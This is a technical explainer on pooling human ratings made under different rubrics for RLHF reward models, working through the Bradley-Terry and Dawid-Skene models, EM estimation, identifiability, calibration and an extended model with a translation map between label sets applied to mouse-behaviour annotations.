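# Reward modelling from raters who use different rubrics: can confusion models recover one latent scale?

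## Why ratings from different rubrics are hard to combine

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model, a program that generates text, using people's judgements of its responses. Developers first use those judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. A rater is the person or AI model that judges the responses. Each rater follows a rubric, which is a set of labels and the criteria for applying them.

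One rater may grade responses from 1 to 7, another may mark them pass or fail, and a third may score them from 0 to 100. A developer who wants to train one reward model on all three must decide how a pass compares with a 5 or a 70. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a model that treats each rater's labels as error-prone reports of an unseen true label and estimates each rater's pattern of errors (the rater's confusion matrix) from the labels alone. Models based on theirs might also estimate how one rubric translates into another, so that the developer would not have to set the conversion by hand. Whether this works depends on how the rubrics differ and on what the developer wants from the scores.

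### From judgements to scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Raters rank or label several responses. If more than one rater has judged a response, the developers aggregate the judgements, for instance by majority vote. They train a reward model on the result, then use its scores to fine-tune the language model. Mixed rubrics introduce errors at the aggregation step, and the reward model is then trained on those errors.

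Most reward models learn from pairs, through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(a) is the score of response a, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To train the reward model, developers replace a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then adjust the model to maximise the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs in the data.

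The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this means that only differences in reward are identifiable, so unlimited data would determine the differences uniquely but not the scores themselves. They also point out that the standard formula assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. A common fix gives each rater a reliability β and writes the probability as σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). This lets some raters be noisier than others, but it can't represent a rater who has only two labels to give. It also leaves the unit of the scores undetermined, since doubling every β and halving every score doesn't change the probabilities.

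The gap between two responses' scores is estimated from how often raters prefer the lower-scored one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each rater adds a personal bias to the true value of each response, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. If every rater always preferred a to b, the training objective would keep rising however wide the gap became. In real datasets, each response is typically compared with only one other, once, so the reward model has to infer how often raters would choose a over b from similar pairs.

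### The forms judgements take

The simplest form of rating is a binary choice between two responses, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs from that dataset and let raters also answer "None", to allow ties; a fifth of the answers stated no preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters also record how much better one response is than the other. In the other main kind of rating, raters score each response on its own. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters also graded each response from 1 to 5, and the raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, graded overall quality from 1 to 7. PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many different language models, has scores from 0 to 100.

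Developers already pool such data, usually in one of two ways. The first is to convert all the ratings into preference pairs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) uses 148,211 preference pairs from a catalogue that includes UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, all of which began as ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that this makes a pair rated 1 and 5 indistinguishable from a pair rated 2 and 3.

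The researchers themselves rescaled HelpSteer's 0–4 ratings and UltraFeedback's 1–10 ratings to a range from 0 to 1, and coded the safe/unsafe labels of a third dataset, BeaverTails, as 1 and 0. Yet they kept HelpSteer's "helpfulness" and UltraFeedback's "helpfulness" as separate targets, because 200 people in the United States had rated the first and GPT-4 had rated the second, under different rubrics. They evidently did not trust that putting the ratings on the same range would make them comparable in meaning.

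### Three raters and four grades

A small example shows why that caution was reasonable. Suppose every response has a true grade from 1 to 4, and three raters label the responses without making mistakes. The first uses all four grades. The second says "pass" for grades 3 and 4 and "fail" otherwise. The third says "excellent" for grade 4 only. The number in brackets is the label rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

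| True grade | Four-grade rater | Pass-fail rater | Excellent-only rater | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0) | fail (0) | not excellent (0) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 (0.33) | fail (0) | not excellent (0) | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 (0.67) | pass (1) | not excellent (0) | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4 (1) | pass (1) | excellent (1) | 1 |

Pooling these numbers as if they shared a scale causes several problems. The pass-fail rater and the excellent-only rater contradict each other on every grade-3 response. If the four grades are equally common, that is a quarter of the data, and any agreement statistic will count it as unreliability, even though neither rater has made an error. Pooling can also put responses in the wrong order. A grade-3 response that only the excellent-only rater has seen scores 0, below the 0.33 that the four-grade rater gives a grade-2 response. If all three rate everything, the means are in the right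 order, but the steps between them are 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. The steps are uneven only because of where the raters draw their lines.

Converting each rater's labels into pairwise comparisons is less likely to put responses in the wrong order, since no rater here ever rates a worse response above a better one, but it loses information. Of the six possible pairs of unequal grades, the four-grade rater can order all six, the pass-fail rater four, and the excellent-only rater three.

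The alternative is to work out which grades each label allows. "Pass" means 3 or 4, and "not excellent" means 1, 2 or 3, so a response with both labels must be a 3. Rescaling and averaging the same two labels gave 0.5 and made the raters seem to disagree.

This reasoning relies on a latent scale, a translation map and nested rubrics. The latent scale is the unseen quality, preference or grade that the modeller assumes all the ratings reflect. Here it is the true grade. Fine labels are those in the most detailed set in the model, and the translation map is the rule that turns each one into a label that a given rubric allows. For the pass-fail rater, it turns 1 and 2 into "fail" and 3 and 4 into "pass". "Pass" is a coarse label because it covers several fine ones. Both two-label rubrics are nested, which means that each fine label falls entirely within one coarse label.

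Nesting fails when a rater's cutoff falls inside a grade. If the pass-fail rater passes the better half of the grade-3 responses and fails the rest, no rule based only on the grade can reproduce the labels, and the best available map gives a probability of passing. When raters cut the same scale at different points, all their rubrics nest in the finer set of labels that uses every cut, but the data may contain no rater who uses that set. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people rated the movements of simulated robots with as many grades as they liked. They chose between 4 and 12 grades, and the researchers trained separate reward models for each person.

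### Why raters disagree

In the example, raters disagreed only because they drew the lines between grades in different places. Real raters also make errors, as when a tired pass-fail rater fails a grade-4 response. They may also judge by different criteria. If one rater passes whatever is factually correct and another passes whatever is polite, no single ordering of the responses fits both.

Differences in threshold, errors and differences in criteria produce different patterns of disagreement. If two raters differ only in where they draw the line, their disagreements all run in one direction, with the excellent-only rater rejecting responses that the pass-fail rater accepts. Errors can produce disagreements in both directions, but these tend to change when the same rater sees the same response again. Disagreements over criteria can also run in both directions, but they persist on a second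 look. To separate the three, a researcher needs responses that several raters have judged, and ideally some that the same rater has judged twice, so a dataset with one rating per response is not enough.

Even with repeated ratings, the division depends partly on what one counts as the truth. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces a label to a shared true value, the rater's own interpretation, the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses. The scheme has no separate term for differences over where to draw the line. It classes a generally strict or lenient style as a stable tendency, but different cut-offs for "offensive" as different interpretations.

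The researchers fitted statistical models to labels for 500 pairs of sentences, where four raters had each decided whether one sentence followed from the other. When they counted any label that differed from the consensus as an error, error rates varied much more between sentence pairs than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30, in log-odds). When they counted a label as an error only if the same rater later rejected it, error rates for the same raters and sentences varied much more between raters (1.19) than between sentence pairs (0.05).

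A difference in criteria may not be a fault to correct. According to Coyne, that depends on why the developer asked for ratings. If raters are there to extend the developer's judgement to new cases, the developer can overrule a rater who departs from it. If they represent a population, their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to learn, and a model that maps everyone onto one latent scale discards that disagreement.

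### Order and size

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets two separate requirements for a reward. "Order preservation" means that the better response gets the higher score. "Margin awareness" means that the gap in score is proportional to the gap in quality. The pooled means in the table meet the first requirement but not the second.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order of responses right, because any increasing transformation of the true reward identifies the good response equally well. This is true for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but reinforcement learning uses the reward values themselves. *PEBS* (2026) proposes a correction for raters' differing scales that leaves accuracy on pairs unchanged but still alters the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each change to the language model.

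GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean score and divides by the standard deviation. This removes any constant offset and any uniform stretching of the scale, but not uneven steps. If the grades in the running example are equally spaced and the group contains one response of each grade, correct scores would give the four responses weights of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The pooled means give −1.05, −0.77, 0.35 and 1.47. Training then pushes the grade-2 response down about three-quarters as hard as the worst one, instead of a third as hard, only because two of the three raters had no label that distinguished the two responses.

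The strength of a preference also matters when comparing improvements across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that improves spelling and style on two others. Counting wins favours the second model. They prove that no algorithm given only which response won can select the most preferred model for every set of preferences and available models. Bradley-Terry scores have the same problem, because people would choose the corrected response almost every time, whether the correction was to spelling or to medical advice. The theorem limits Sun and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it, because their argument covers choices between responses, while the theorem concerns trade-offs between improvements on different prompts.

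A model that predicts scores accurately also tends to order them correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs. But correct ordering does not ensure accurate scores, and grades by themselves give only an order. Kharyal and colleagues define the acceptable reward functions as those that place every higher-rated behaviour above every lower-rated one, and prove that no training objective can narrow that set without a further assumption. The calculation above made such an assumption when it used equal spacing.

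Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting the sizes of preferences directly. They asked five raters how much they would pay to have one response replaced by the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of data being predicted, but the result does suggest that the amounts contain information that the choices lack. Money still did not give the raters a common unit. Before pooling the data, they divided each rater's amounts by that rater's own standard deviation. This is also a translation map, and it is correct only if the raters saw pairs that differed in quality to about the same extent.

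## Anaesthetists' ratings: the Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops a model for patient records, where many entries depend on who made them. Its data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form about each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before an operation from 1 to 4. One anaesthetist graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four graded them once, for a total of 315 grades.

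All five anaesthetists used the same four labels, so no translation between rubrics was needed, but they still disagreed. The first patient received a 1 every time. The second received 3, 3 and 3 from the one who repeated the exercise and 4, 3, 3 and 4 from the others. The third received 1, 1 and 2 from the repeat rater and 2, 1, 2 and 2 from the others. A simple vote puts the third patient in grade 2 by four to three, but it counts one anaesthetist three times and gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one.

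### The model

The class prior p(k) is the share of patients whose true grade is k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, whose entry a_j(l | k) is the probability that rater j gives label l to a patient whose true grade is k. The matrix has one row for each true grade, and each row sums to 1. If a rater never errs, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

The model assumes conditional independence: once the true grade is fixed, each rater's label is a separate random draw from the matching row of that rater's matrix. If y_ij is the label that rater j gave patient i, the probability of all the labels for patient i is

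P(y_i) = Σ_k p(k) × Π_j a_j(y_ij | k).

The sum runs over the possible true grades because the true grade is unknown. The product includes only the ratings that exist, so a rater who skipped a patient contributes no factor for that patient, and the repeat rater's three grades contribute three. Multiplying P(y_i) over all patients gives the likelihood of the dataset. The user guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, gives the same expression and traces it to the 1979 paper.

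A confusion matrix can represent a consistent bias as well as random error. Suppose a rater gives a 3 to every patient whose true grade is 2 and to nobody else. A majority vote would count each 3 as a vote for the wrong grade. In the Dawid-Skene model, once the rater's matrix is known, each 3 is conclusive evidence of a true 2. The model is therefore a candidate for translating between rubrics.

The model needs many parameters. With four grades, each row of a confusion matrix has three free entries, so each anaesthetist needs 12 parameters and all five need 60. The class prior adds three more, for a total of 63 parameters estimated from 315 grades. If the true score had as many values as the rater's scale, a rater with seven grades would need 42 parameters, and a rater who scores from 0 to 100 would need 10,100.

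### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the true grades and the error rates when neither is known. It alternates between using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true grade from the current error rates, and re-estimating the error rates from counts weighted by those probabilities. We write q_i(k) for the current probability that patient i's true grade is k.

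1. Start with a rough guess at every q_i(k). The share of votes is a common choice, which gives the third patient 4/7 for grade 2 and 3/7 for grade 1.
2. In the maximisation step, treat these probabilities as fractional counts. Set p(k) to the average of q_i(k) over all patients. Set a_j(l | k) to the sum of q_i(k) over the ratings in which rater j gave label l, divided by the sum of q_i(k) over all of rater j's ratings.
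3. In the expectation step, recompute the probabilities with the new parameters: q_i(k) = p(k) Π_j a_j(y_ij | k) / Σ_h p(h) Π_j a_j(y_ij | h).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

To illustrate the expectation step, suppose two grades, good and bad, are equally common. Rater A is correct with probability 0.9, and raters B and C with probability 0.6 each, whichever grade is true. A calls a response good, while B and C call it bad. The equal priors cancel, so the weight for good is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for bad is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of good is 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, even though the majority said bad.

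The votes add on a logarithmic scale. A contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 towards good, and B and C each contribute log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 towards bad. It would take six raters like B to outvote A.

In the next maximisation step, this response counts as 0.8 of a good one and 0.2 of a bad one. A gains 0.8 of a correct label, and B and C each gain 0.8 of an error. Raters who agree with the current guess therefore have more influence on the next one, so the starting guess matters. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. But Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that the algorithm may settle on a local maximum of the likelihood instead of the global one.

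EM can produce very inaccurate labels when it starts from poor estimates. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, used machine classifiers as raters on a dataset with four classes. When every classifier labelled every item, EM started from majority votes got 2.9% of the final labels wrong. When each classifier labelled an item with probability one half, the same procedure's error rate rose to 66.5%, although a plain majority vote got only 4.8% wrong. Starting EM from a different estimate of the confusion matrices reduced the error rate to 4.4%, so the starting estimates caused the high error rate, rather than the model.

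Their results for human raters were much better. On three sets of labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, EM, initialised with majority votes, cut the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%.

### When error rates are identifiable

Finding the maximum of the likelihood is of little use if several sets of error rates reach it, and with two raters, many do. Suppose good and bad responses are equally common and two raters are each correct 90% of the time. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of responses. A perfect rater and one who is correct 82% of the time would also agree on 82%. Both pairs would produce exactly the same table of labels, so no amount of data could tell them apart.

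A third rater settles the matter. If all three are correct 90% of the time, every pair agrees on 82% of responses. If instead rater 1 were perfect and the others were correct 82% of the time, those two would agree with each other on only 70%. More generally, when each rater has a single accuracy s_j for both grades, the agreement rate g between raters 1 and 2 satisfies

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2s₁ − 1)(2s₂ − 1).

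Three such equations determine the three accuracies, because (2s₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1). In the example the right-hand side is 0.64, so 2s₁ − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and s₁ is 0.9 or 0.1.

The two solutions differ by label swapping. If the names of two grades are swapped, three raters who were right 90% of the time become three who are wrong 90% of the time, but the data stay the same. The names of four grades can be assigned in 24 ways, all of which fit equally well. Researchers usually choose among them by assuming that raters give the correct label more often than any other. That assumption determines which grade gets which name, but not how strict the grades are. If all five anaesthetists were lenient in the same way, the model would return lenient "true" grades and low error rates.

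For full confusion matrices, the argument uses a three-way table, or tensor, of how often each combination of three raters' labels occurs. Under conditional independence, this table is a sum with one term for each true grade, and each term is a product of one row from each rater's matrix. A two-way table can usually be split into a sum of such products in many ways, as the example with two raters showed, but a three-way table often has only one split.

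A theorem of Joseph Kruskal's guarantees that the split is unique, apart from the order of the grades, if the Kruskal ranks of the raters' confusion matrices add up to at least 2K + M − 1, where K is the number of grades and M is the number of raters. A matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. For four grades and three raters, the threshold is 10. Three raters whose rows are all linearly independent have a total of 12, but if one of them labels at random, that rater's rows are identical and contribute only 1, so the total falls to 9. A rater with fewer labels than there are grades also falls short of full rank, which is one reason coarse rubrics need extra structure.

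### How much overlap the raters need

A proof that assumes unlimited data gives little assurance about estimates from 45 patients. Five raters with four grades can produce 1,024 combinations of labels, far too many to estimate the probability of each from so few forms. A table of these combinations has 64 cells for three raters and 16 for two. Ibrahim and colleagues (2019) calculate that estimating a three-way table to a given accuracy takes at least about K times as many shared items as estimating a two-way table. They therefore looked for conditions under which pairs of raters are enough.

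Their method combines the tables for many different pairs. It works most easily if each grade has a specialist, a rater who recognises that grade reliably and never gives its label to anything else. When the specialist for grade 3 labels an item 3, the true grade must be 3, so another rater's labels for those items reveal row 3 of that rater's confusion matrix. The researcher doesn't need to know who the specialists are, because the algorithm can find them from the pairwise tables. Once the columns are rescaled to sum to 1, every other column is a mixture of the specialists' columns, so the algorithm looks for the most extreme columns.

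Near-specialists are also sufficient. The researchers prove an upper bound on the error in the estimated matrix. This bound grows with the specialists' impurity and shrinks as raters share more items. A single well-trained rater can be the specialist for every grade if the others have labelled some of the same items. The researchers suggest assigning work so that every pair of raters shares a certain number of items.

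They also prove a result that allows less reliable specialists but requires two separate groups of raters, each with adequate specialists for all grades. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show that one set of specialists is enough if the table for every pair of raters is available. Many pairs share no items, so the paper also shows how to fill in the missing tables.

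Suppose raters 1 and 2 have no items in common, but rater 3 shares items with rater 2, and rater 4 shares items with both rater 1 and rater 3. If R₁₂ is the missing table, then with unlimited data

R₁₂ = R₁₄ R₃₄⁻¹ R₃₂.

The shared items are linking items, which connect two raters who never judged the same item. The calculation requires R₃₄ to be invertible, so raters 3 and 4, who provide the links, must both distinguish all the grades. If their labels barely depend on the true grade, small errors in the observed tables become large errors in the missing table.

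Guaranteed identifiability brought only modest gains on the Mechanical Turk data. The more accurate of the 2019 paper's two pairwise algorithms had error rates of 29.2%, 11.1% and 7.1%, each less than one percentage point below ordinary EM's. The gains were larger on the sparse classifier data, where the pairwise method gave EM a better starting point.

### Grades without an order

The Dawid-Skene likelihood treats grades as unordered categories, so it doesn't place grade 2 between grades 1 and 3. Swapping the labels 1 and 3 throughout the anaesthetists' data would swap the corresponding rows and columns of every confusion matrix and leave the fit exactly as good. The probabilities of mistaking a 1 for a 2 and a 1 for a 4 are separate cells in the same row, and the estimate for one doesn't inform the estimate for the other.

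The anaesthetists' errors did follow the order of the grades. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) refitted the data with a Bayesian version of the model, which starts from a prior distribution over plausible error rates, and estimated that most errors were one grade off. Different thresholds or random slips on borderline patients could both produce this pattern, and a confusion matrix can't separate them because it counts both in the same cells.

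A model that assumed the grades were ordered could use far fewer parameters, since three thresholds are enough to divide a continuous scale into four grades. The confusion matrix's extra parameters are useful if raters make odd errors, such as using one label for two unrelated kinds of case. When the labels are grades of quality, many of those parameters serve to rule out error patterns that hardly anyone expected.

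The missing order also matters for a reward model. Suppose the Dawid-Skene model gives a response a 0.5 probability of being grade 1 and a 0.5 probability of being grade 3. Averaging the grades gives 2, the same score as a response that is certainly a 2. Whether the two responses deserve equal rewards depends on the distances between grades, which the model has no parameter for. The developer must separately choose a number for each grade, so at this stage the model has recovered latent categories but not a latent scale.

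### When raters make the same mistakes

Conditional independence lets the model multiply the raters' probabilities. Suppose good and bad responses are equally common, and three raters, each correct 80% of the time, all call a response good. If their errors are independent, the probability that the response is good is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.985. If the raters always give the same label, the second and third labels add no information, and the probability is still 0.8.

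Estimating the error rates can make matters worse, because the model infers accuracy from agreement. Suppose raters A and B always give the same label and are correct 80% of the time, while C judges independently and is correct 90% of the time. A and B each agree with C on 74% of responses. The agreement formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for A and B and 74% for C. The fitted model therefore assigns complete certainty to A and B's shared label, although it is wrong on a fifth of the responses. When C disagrees with them, their label is right only 31% of the time.

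With three raters and two grades, a researcher could not detect the mistake from the labels. The three-way table has seven free numbers and the model has seven parameters (one for the prior and two for each rater), so the model reproduces the table exactly. With a fourth rater, the table would have 15 free numbers and the model nine parameters, so the labels could reveal a poor fit.

The model treats the repeat rater's three grades for each patient as independent draws, but they may well be dependent, because someone who misreads a form in a particular way may do so again several weeks later. The fourth patient received 2, 2 and 2 from that rater and 3, 1, 2 and 1 from the others. The three matching grades are good evidence that the rater is consistent, but weaker evidence of the patient's true grade.

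Raters can also err on the same items without contact, because some items are hard. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue that the Dawid-Skene model misses important features of rating data because it has no terms for individual items. They add terms for an item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and guessing.

The Dawid-Skene model can be overconfident when some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose three raters are each correct 99% of the time on easy responses and 60% of the time on hard ones, and that half the responses are of each kind. The model would estimate each rater's accuracy at about 85%. When all three agreed, it would assign their label a 99.5% probability of being correct, but such labels would be correct only 94.9% of the time, an error rate about ten times what the model implied.

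One remedy is to model the dependence. In their 2024 review, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method that sorts raters into groups by how their labels correlate. Each group has its own unseen label, which depends on the true label through the group's confusion matrix, and the members' labels depend on the group's label. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, this method was more accurate than the ordinary model. The simulated data matched the method's assumptions, so the test doesn't show how well it would find groups among real raters, including those who share a criterion that others reject.

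### Calibration on real data

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the labels are correct, so that labels given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested this on 39 datasets with human raters and reference labels. They grouped the predictions into bands by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid-Skene and 12.0 for majority voting, with each label's share of the votes used as its majority-voting probability.

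Dawid-Skene was overconfident and majority voting was underconfident. Both patterns also appeared when language models served as the raters. Majority voting was underconfident because the vote share can understate the probability that the majority is right. For example, if two grades are equally common, ten independent raters are each correct 70% of the time, and seven of them say good, the vote share is 0.7 but the probability of good is 0.97.

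Singer and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when the data come from the assumed model. Dawid-Skene's overconfidence on real data must therefore come from wrong assumptions or from error rates that EM has estimated badly. Correlated raters would produce it, as the calculations above show, but the study did not measure correlation, and its theory assumes conditional independence.

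For the third patient in the anaesthetists' data, who received four 2s and three 1s, Pullin and colleagues obtained a probability of 0.98 for grade 2 when they used the single best-fitting set of error rates, but 0.62 when they averaged over many plausible sets. With only 45 patients, the data are compatible with a wide range of error rates, and using only the best-fitting set ignores that uncertainty.

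The difference would be large in a reward model. If 0.98 and 0.62 were estimates of how often people prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn them into score gaps of 3.9 and 0.5.

Singer and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, a simple correction that raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for two grades become 0.875 and 0.125. Temperature scaling reduced Dawid-Skene's average gap on the human datasets from 13.6 to 5.9 points. It never changes which label is the most probable, so it could not stop A and B from outvoting C. Choosing T also requires some items with known true labels, which may not exist for preferences.

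## Mouse behaviour under four label sets: adding a translation map

The five anaesthetists all chose from the same four grades. At the Medical Research Council's Harwell Institute in Oxfordshire, eleven raters labelled the behaviour of mice living three to a cage, using four lists of behaviours that varied between recordings. Together the lists covered thirteen behaviours, including grooming, drinking, resting and climbing, but none included all thirteen.

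In *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model*, Camilleri and Williams (2020) fitted a single model to all of these ratings. They point out that mismatched label sets are common in research. Scientists may realise halfway through a study that one activity deserves several labels, or ask a specialist to watch for a few behaviours and lump the rest together. Rating everything again is expensive, and discarding the older ratings wastes data. Their model therefore adds a translation map between the label a rater has in mind and the label the rubric lets the rater write down.

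### From the true label to the recorded one

The model has three variables for each rating. Z is the true label. U is the fine label the rater would give if the full set of labels were available. Y is the label the rater records, which depends on U and on the rubric s (the paper calls a rubric a "schema"). Nobody observes Z or U.

Each rater j has a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix, written ψ_j(u | z), which links Z to U and covers the full set of fine labels whichever rubric the rater is using. The translation map ω then turns U into Y:

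ω(y | u, s) = 1 if label y covers u under rubric s, and 0 otherwise.

Camilleri and Williams call ω the inter-schema adapter. They set it from their knowledge of the rubrics and kept it fixed, so it adds no parameters to estimate. It is the same for every rater, so ψ has to capture all differences between raters. With thirteen labels, each rater's confusion matrix has 13 × 12 = 156 free entries. Eleven raters need 1,716, and the class prior p(z) adds another 12.

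Since U is hidden, the probability of a recorded label is a sum over every fine label that could have led to it:

P(Y = y | Z = z) = Σ_{u in y} ψ_j(u | z).

For the pass-fail rater in the running example, the probability of passing a grade-3 response is ψ(3 | 3) + ψ(4 | 3), because the rater may either see it as a 3 or mistake it for a 4. When a rubric contains every fine label, each sum has a single term and the model is ordinary Dawid-Skene. A map of 0s and 1s works only for nested rubrics.

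### Solving the running example

If neither rater ever errs, a response that the pass-fail rater passes and the excellent-only rater calls "not excellent" must be a grade 3. Suppose instead that each rater perceives the true grade with probability 0.7 and each of the other three grades with probability 0.1, and that the four grades are equally common.

| True grade | Probability of "pass" | Probability of "not excellent" | Product | Probability of this grade |
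|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.32. Grade 3 is still the best guess, but there is a 27% chance that the response deserved to fail. The label "not excellent" counts against grade 4 but doesn't help distinguish the other three grades. If the four-grade rater is equally accurate and also gives the response a 3, the probability of grade 3 rises to 0.89. Combining the three labels required no rescaling, even though they come from three different rubrics.

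### The changed algorithm

Expectation-maximisation works as before, except that the expectation step now has to estimate the rater's unseen fine label as well as the true one. For item i, with y_ij the label that rater j recorded, the probability of each true label is

q_i(z) ∝ p(z) × Π_j Σ_{u in y_ij} ψ_j(u | z).

The joint probability that the true label is z and the rater had u in mind is

r_ij(u, z) = q_i(z) × ψ_j(u | z) / Σ_{v in y_ij} ψ_j(v | z)

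if y_ij covers u, and 0 if it doesn't. In the worked example, grade 3 has a weight of 0.545. The pass-fail rater is seven times as likely to see a grade-3 response as a 3 than as a 4, so that weight splits into 0.477 for a correct 3 and 0.068 for a 3 mistaken for a 4.

The maximisation step treats these weights as counts. Camilleri and Williams also put a prior distribution on the parameters, which amounts to adding one imaginary count to every cell. With N items and K fine labels, the updates are

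p(z) = (Σ_i q_i(z) + 1) / (N + K)

ψ_j(u | z) = (Σ_i r_ij(u, z) + 1) / (Σ_i q_i(z) + K),

where the sums in the second line run over the items that rater j labelled. The imaginary counts stop the algorithm from concluding that an error is impossible because it hasn't happened yet.

Each matrix started with about 0.89 on the diagonal and 0.009 in every other cell, which amounts to assuming that the raters are competent. This start did better on held-out data than the best of 30 random starts. It also discourages label swapping, because the search begins near the solution in which every label has its usual name.

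### What a blank means

The data cover 27.5 hours in 55 half-hour segments, divided into one-second moments. Two or three of the eleven raters labelled each segment, all using the same rubric, so no moment has ratings under two rubrics and there are no linking items in the usual sense. Raters who worked under more than one rubric link the rubrics, as does the shared prior p(z), which assumes that the mice divided their time among the thirteen behaviours in the same way whichever rubric was in use. If the laboratory had used one rubric for livelier mice, the model could not have accounted for the difference.

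None of the rubrics had a label for "something else". The laboratory told raters to leave a moment blank if the behaviour fitted none of the available labels or if they were unsure. The first kind of blank narrows the behaviour down to those the rubric omits, while the second is missing data. Camilleri and Williams recorded a moment as "not in schema" only if all its raters had left it blank, and treated every other blank as missing. They reasoned that trained raters would rarely all be unsure at once. As a check, they looked at how often all the raters had left a moment blank. This depended on the rubric and was almost zero for rubrics I and III.

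The rule has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose two raters watch a behaviour that their rubric omits, and each independently recognises this with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks a wrong label. Both leave a blank 81% of the time. Another 18% of the time, one leaves a blank and the other picks a wrong label, and the rule discards the blank and keeps the wrong label. The rule also ensures that raters never disagree about "not in schema", which makes them look more reliable on that label than they are and breaks the conditional independence assumption. A preference dataset in which raters may skip a pair has a similar ambiguity, since a skip can mean that the rater saw a tie or didn't understand the question.

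The researchers avoided the problem in their next dataset. *Of Mice and Mates* (Camilleri, Bains and Williams, 2023) describes 200 two-minute clips for which a trained observer chose among seven labels, including "Other", or marked the mouse "Not Observable". The researchers treat "Not Observable" as missing data, because a mouse that is out of sight must still be doing something that one of the seven labels covers.

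### Results on the real ratings

The mice's true behaviour is unknown, so Camilleri and Williams tested how well the model predicted held-out ratings. They divided the segments into eleven groups, with different mice in each group, and repeatedly trained on ten and tested on the eleventh. For comparison, they fitted a separate Dawid-Skene model to each rubric, with "not in schema" as an extra label. The score is the log probability a model assigns to the held-out ratings of one moment, averaged over moments, so higher is better.

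| Rubric | Segments | Separate models | One model with the map | Information per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 13 | −3.27 | −2.68 | 1.48 |
| II | 15 | −3.23 | −2.29 | 0.87 |
| III | 17 | −2.65 | −2.48 | 1.47 |
| IV | 10 | −5.07 | −2.01 | 0.95 |
| All | 55 | −3.40 | −2.39 | |

The overall gain of 1.01 means the combined model assigned the held-out ratings about 2.7 times as much probability, on a geometric average. The gain was by far the largest for rubric IV, which had the fewest segments, and smallest for rubric III, which had the most. This suggests much of the benefit came from having more data about each rater. A separate model for rubric IV was trained on about nine segments, while the combined model was trained on about 50. Some raters hardly appear under some rubrics, and the combined model could use what it had learned about them under other rubrics.

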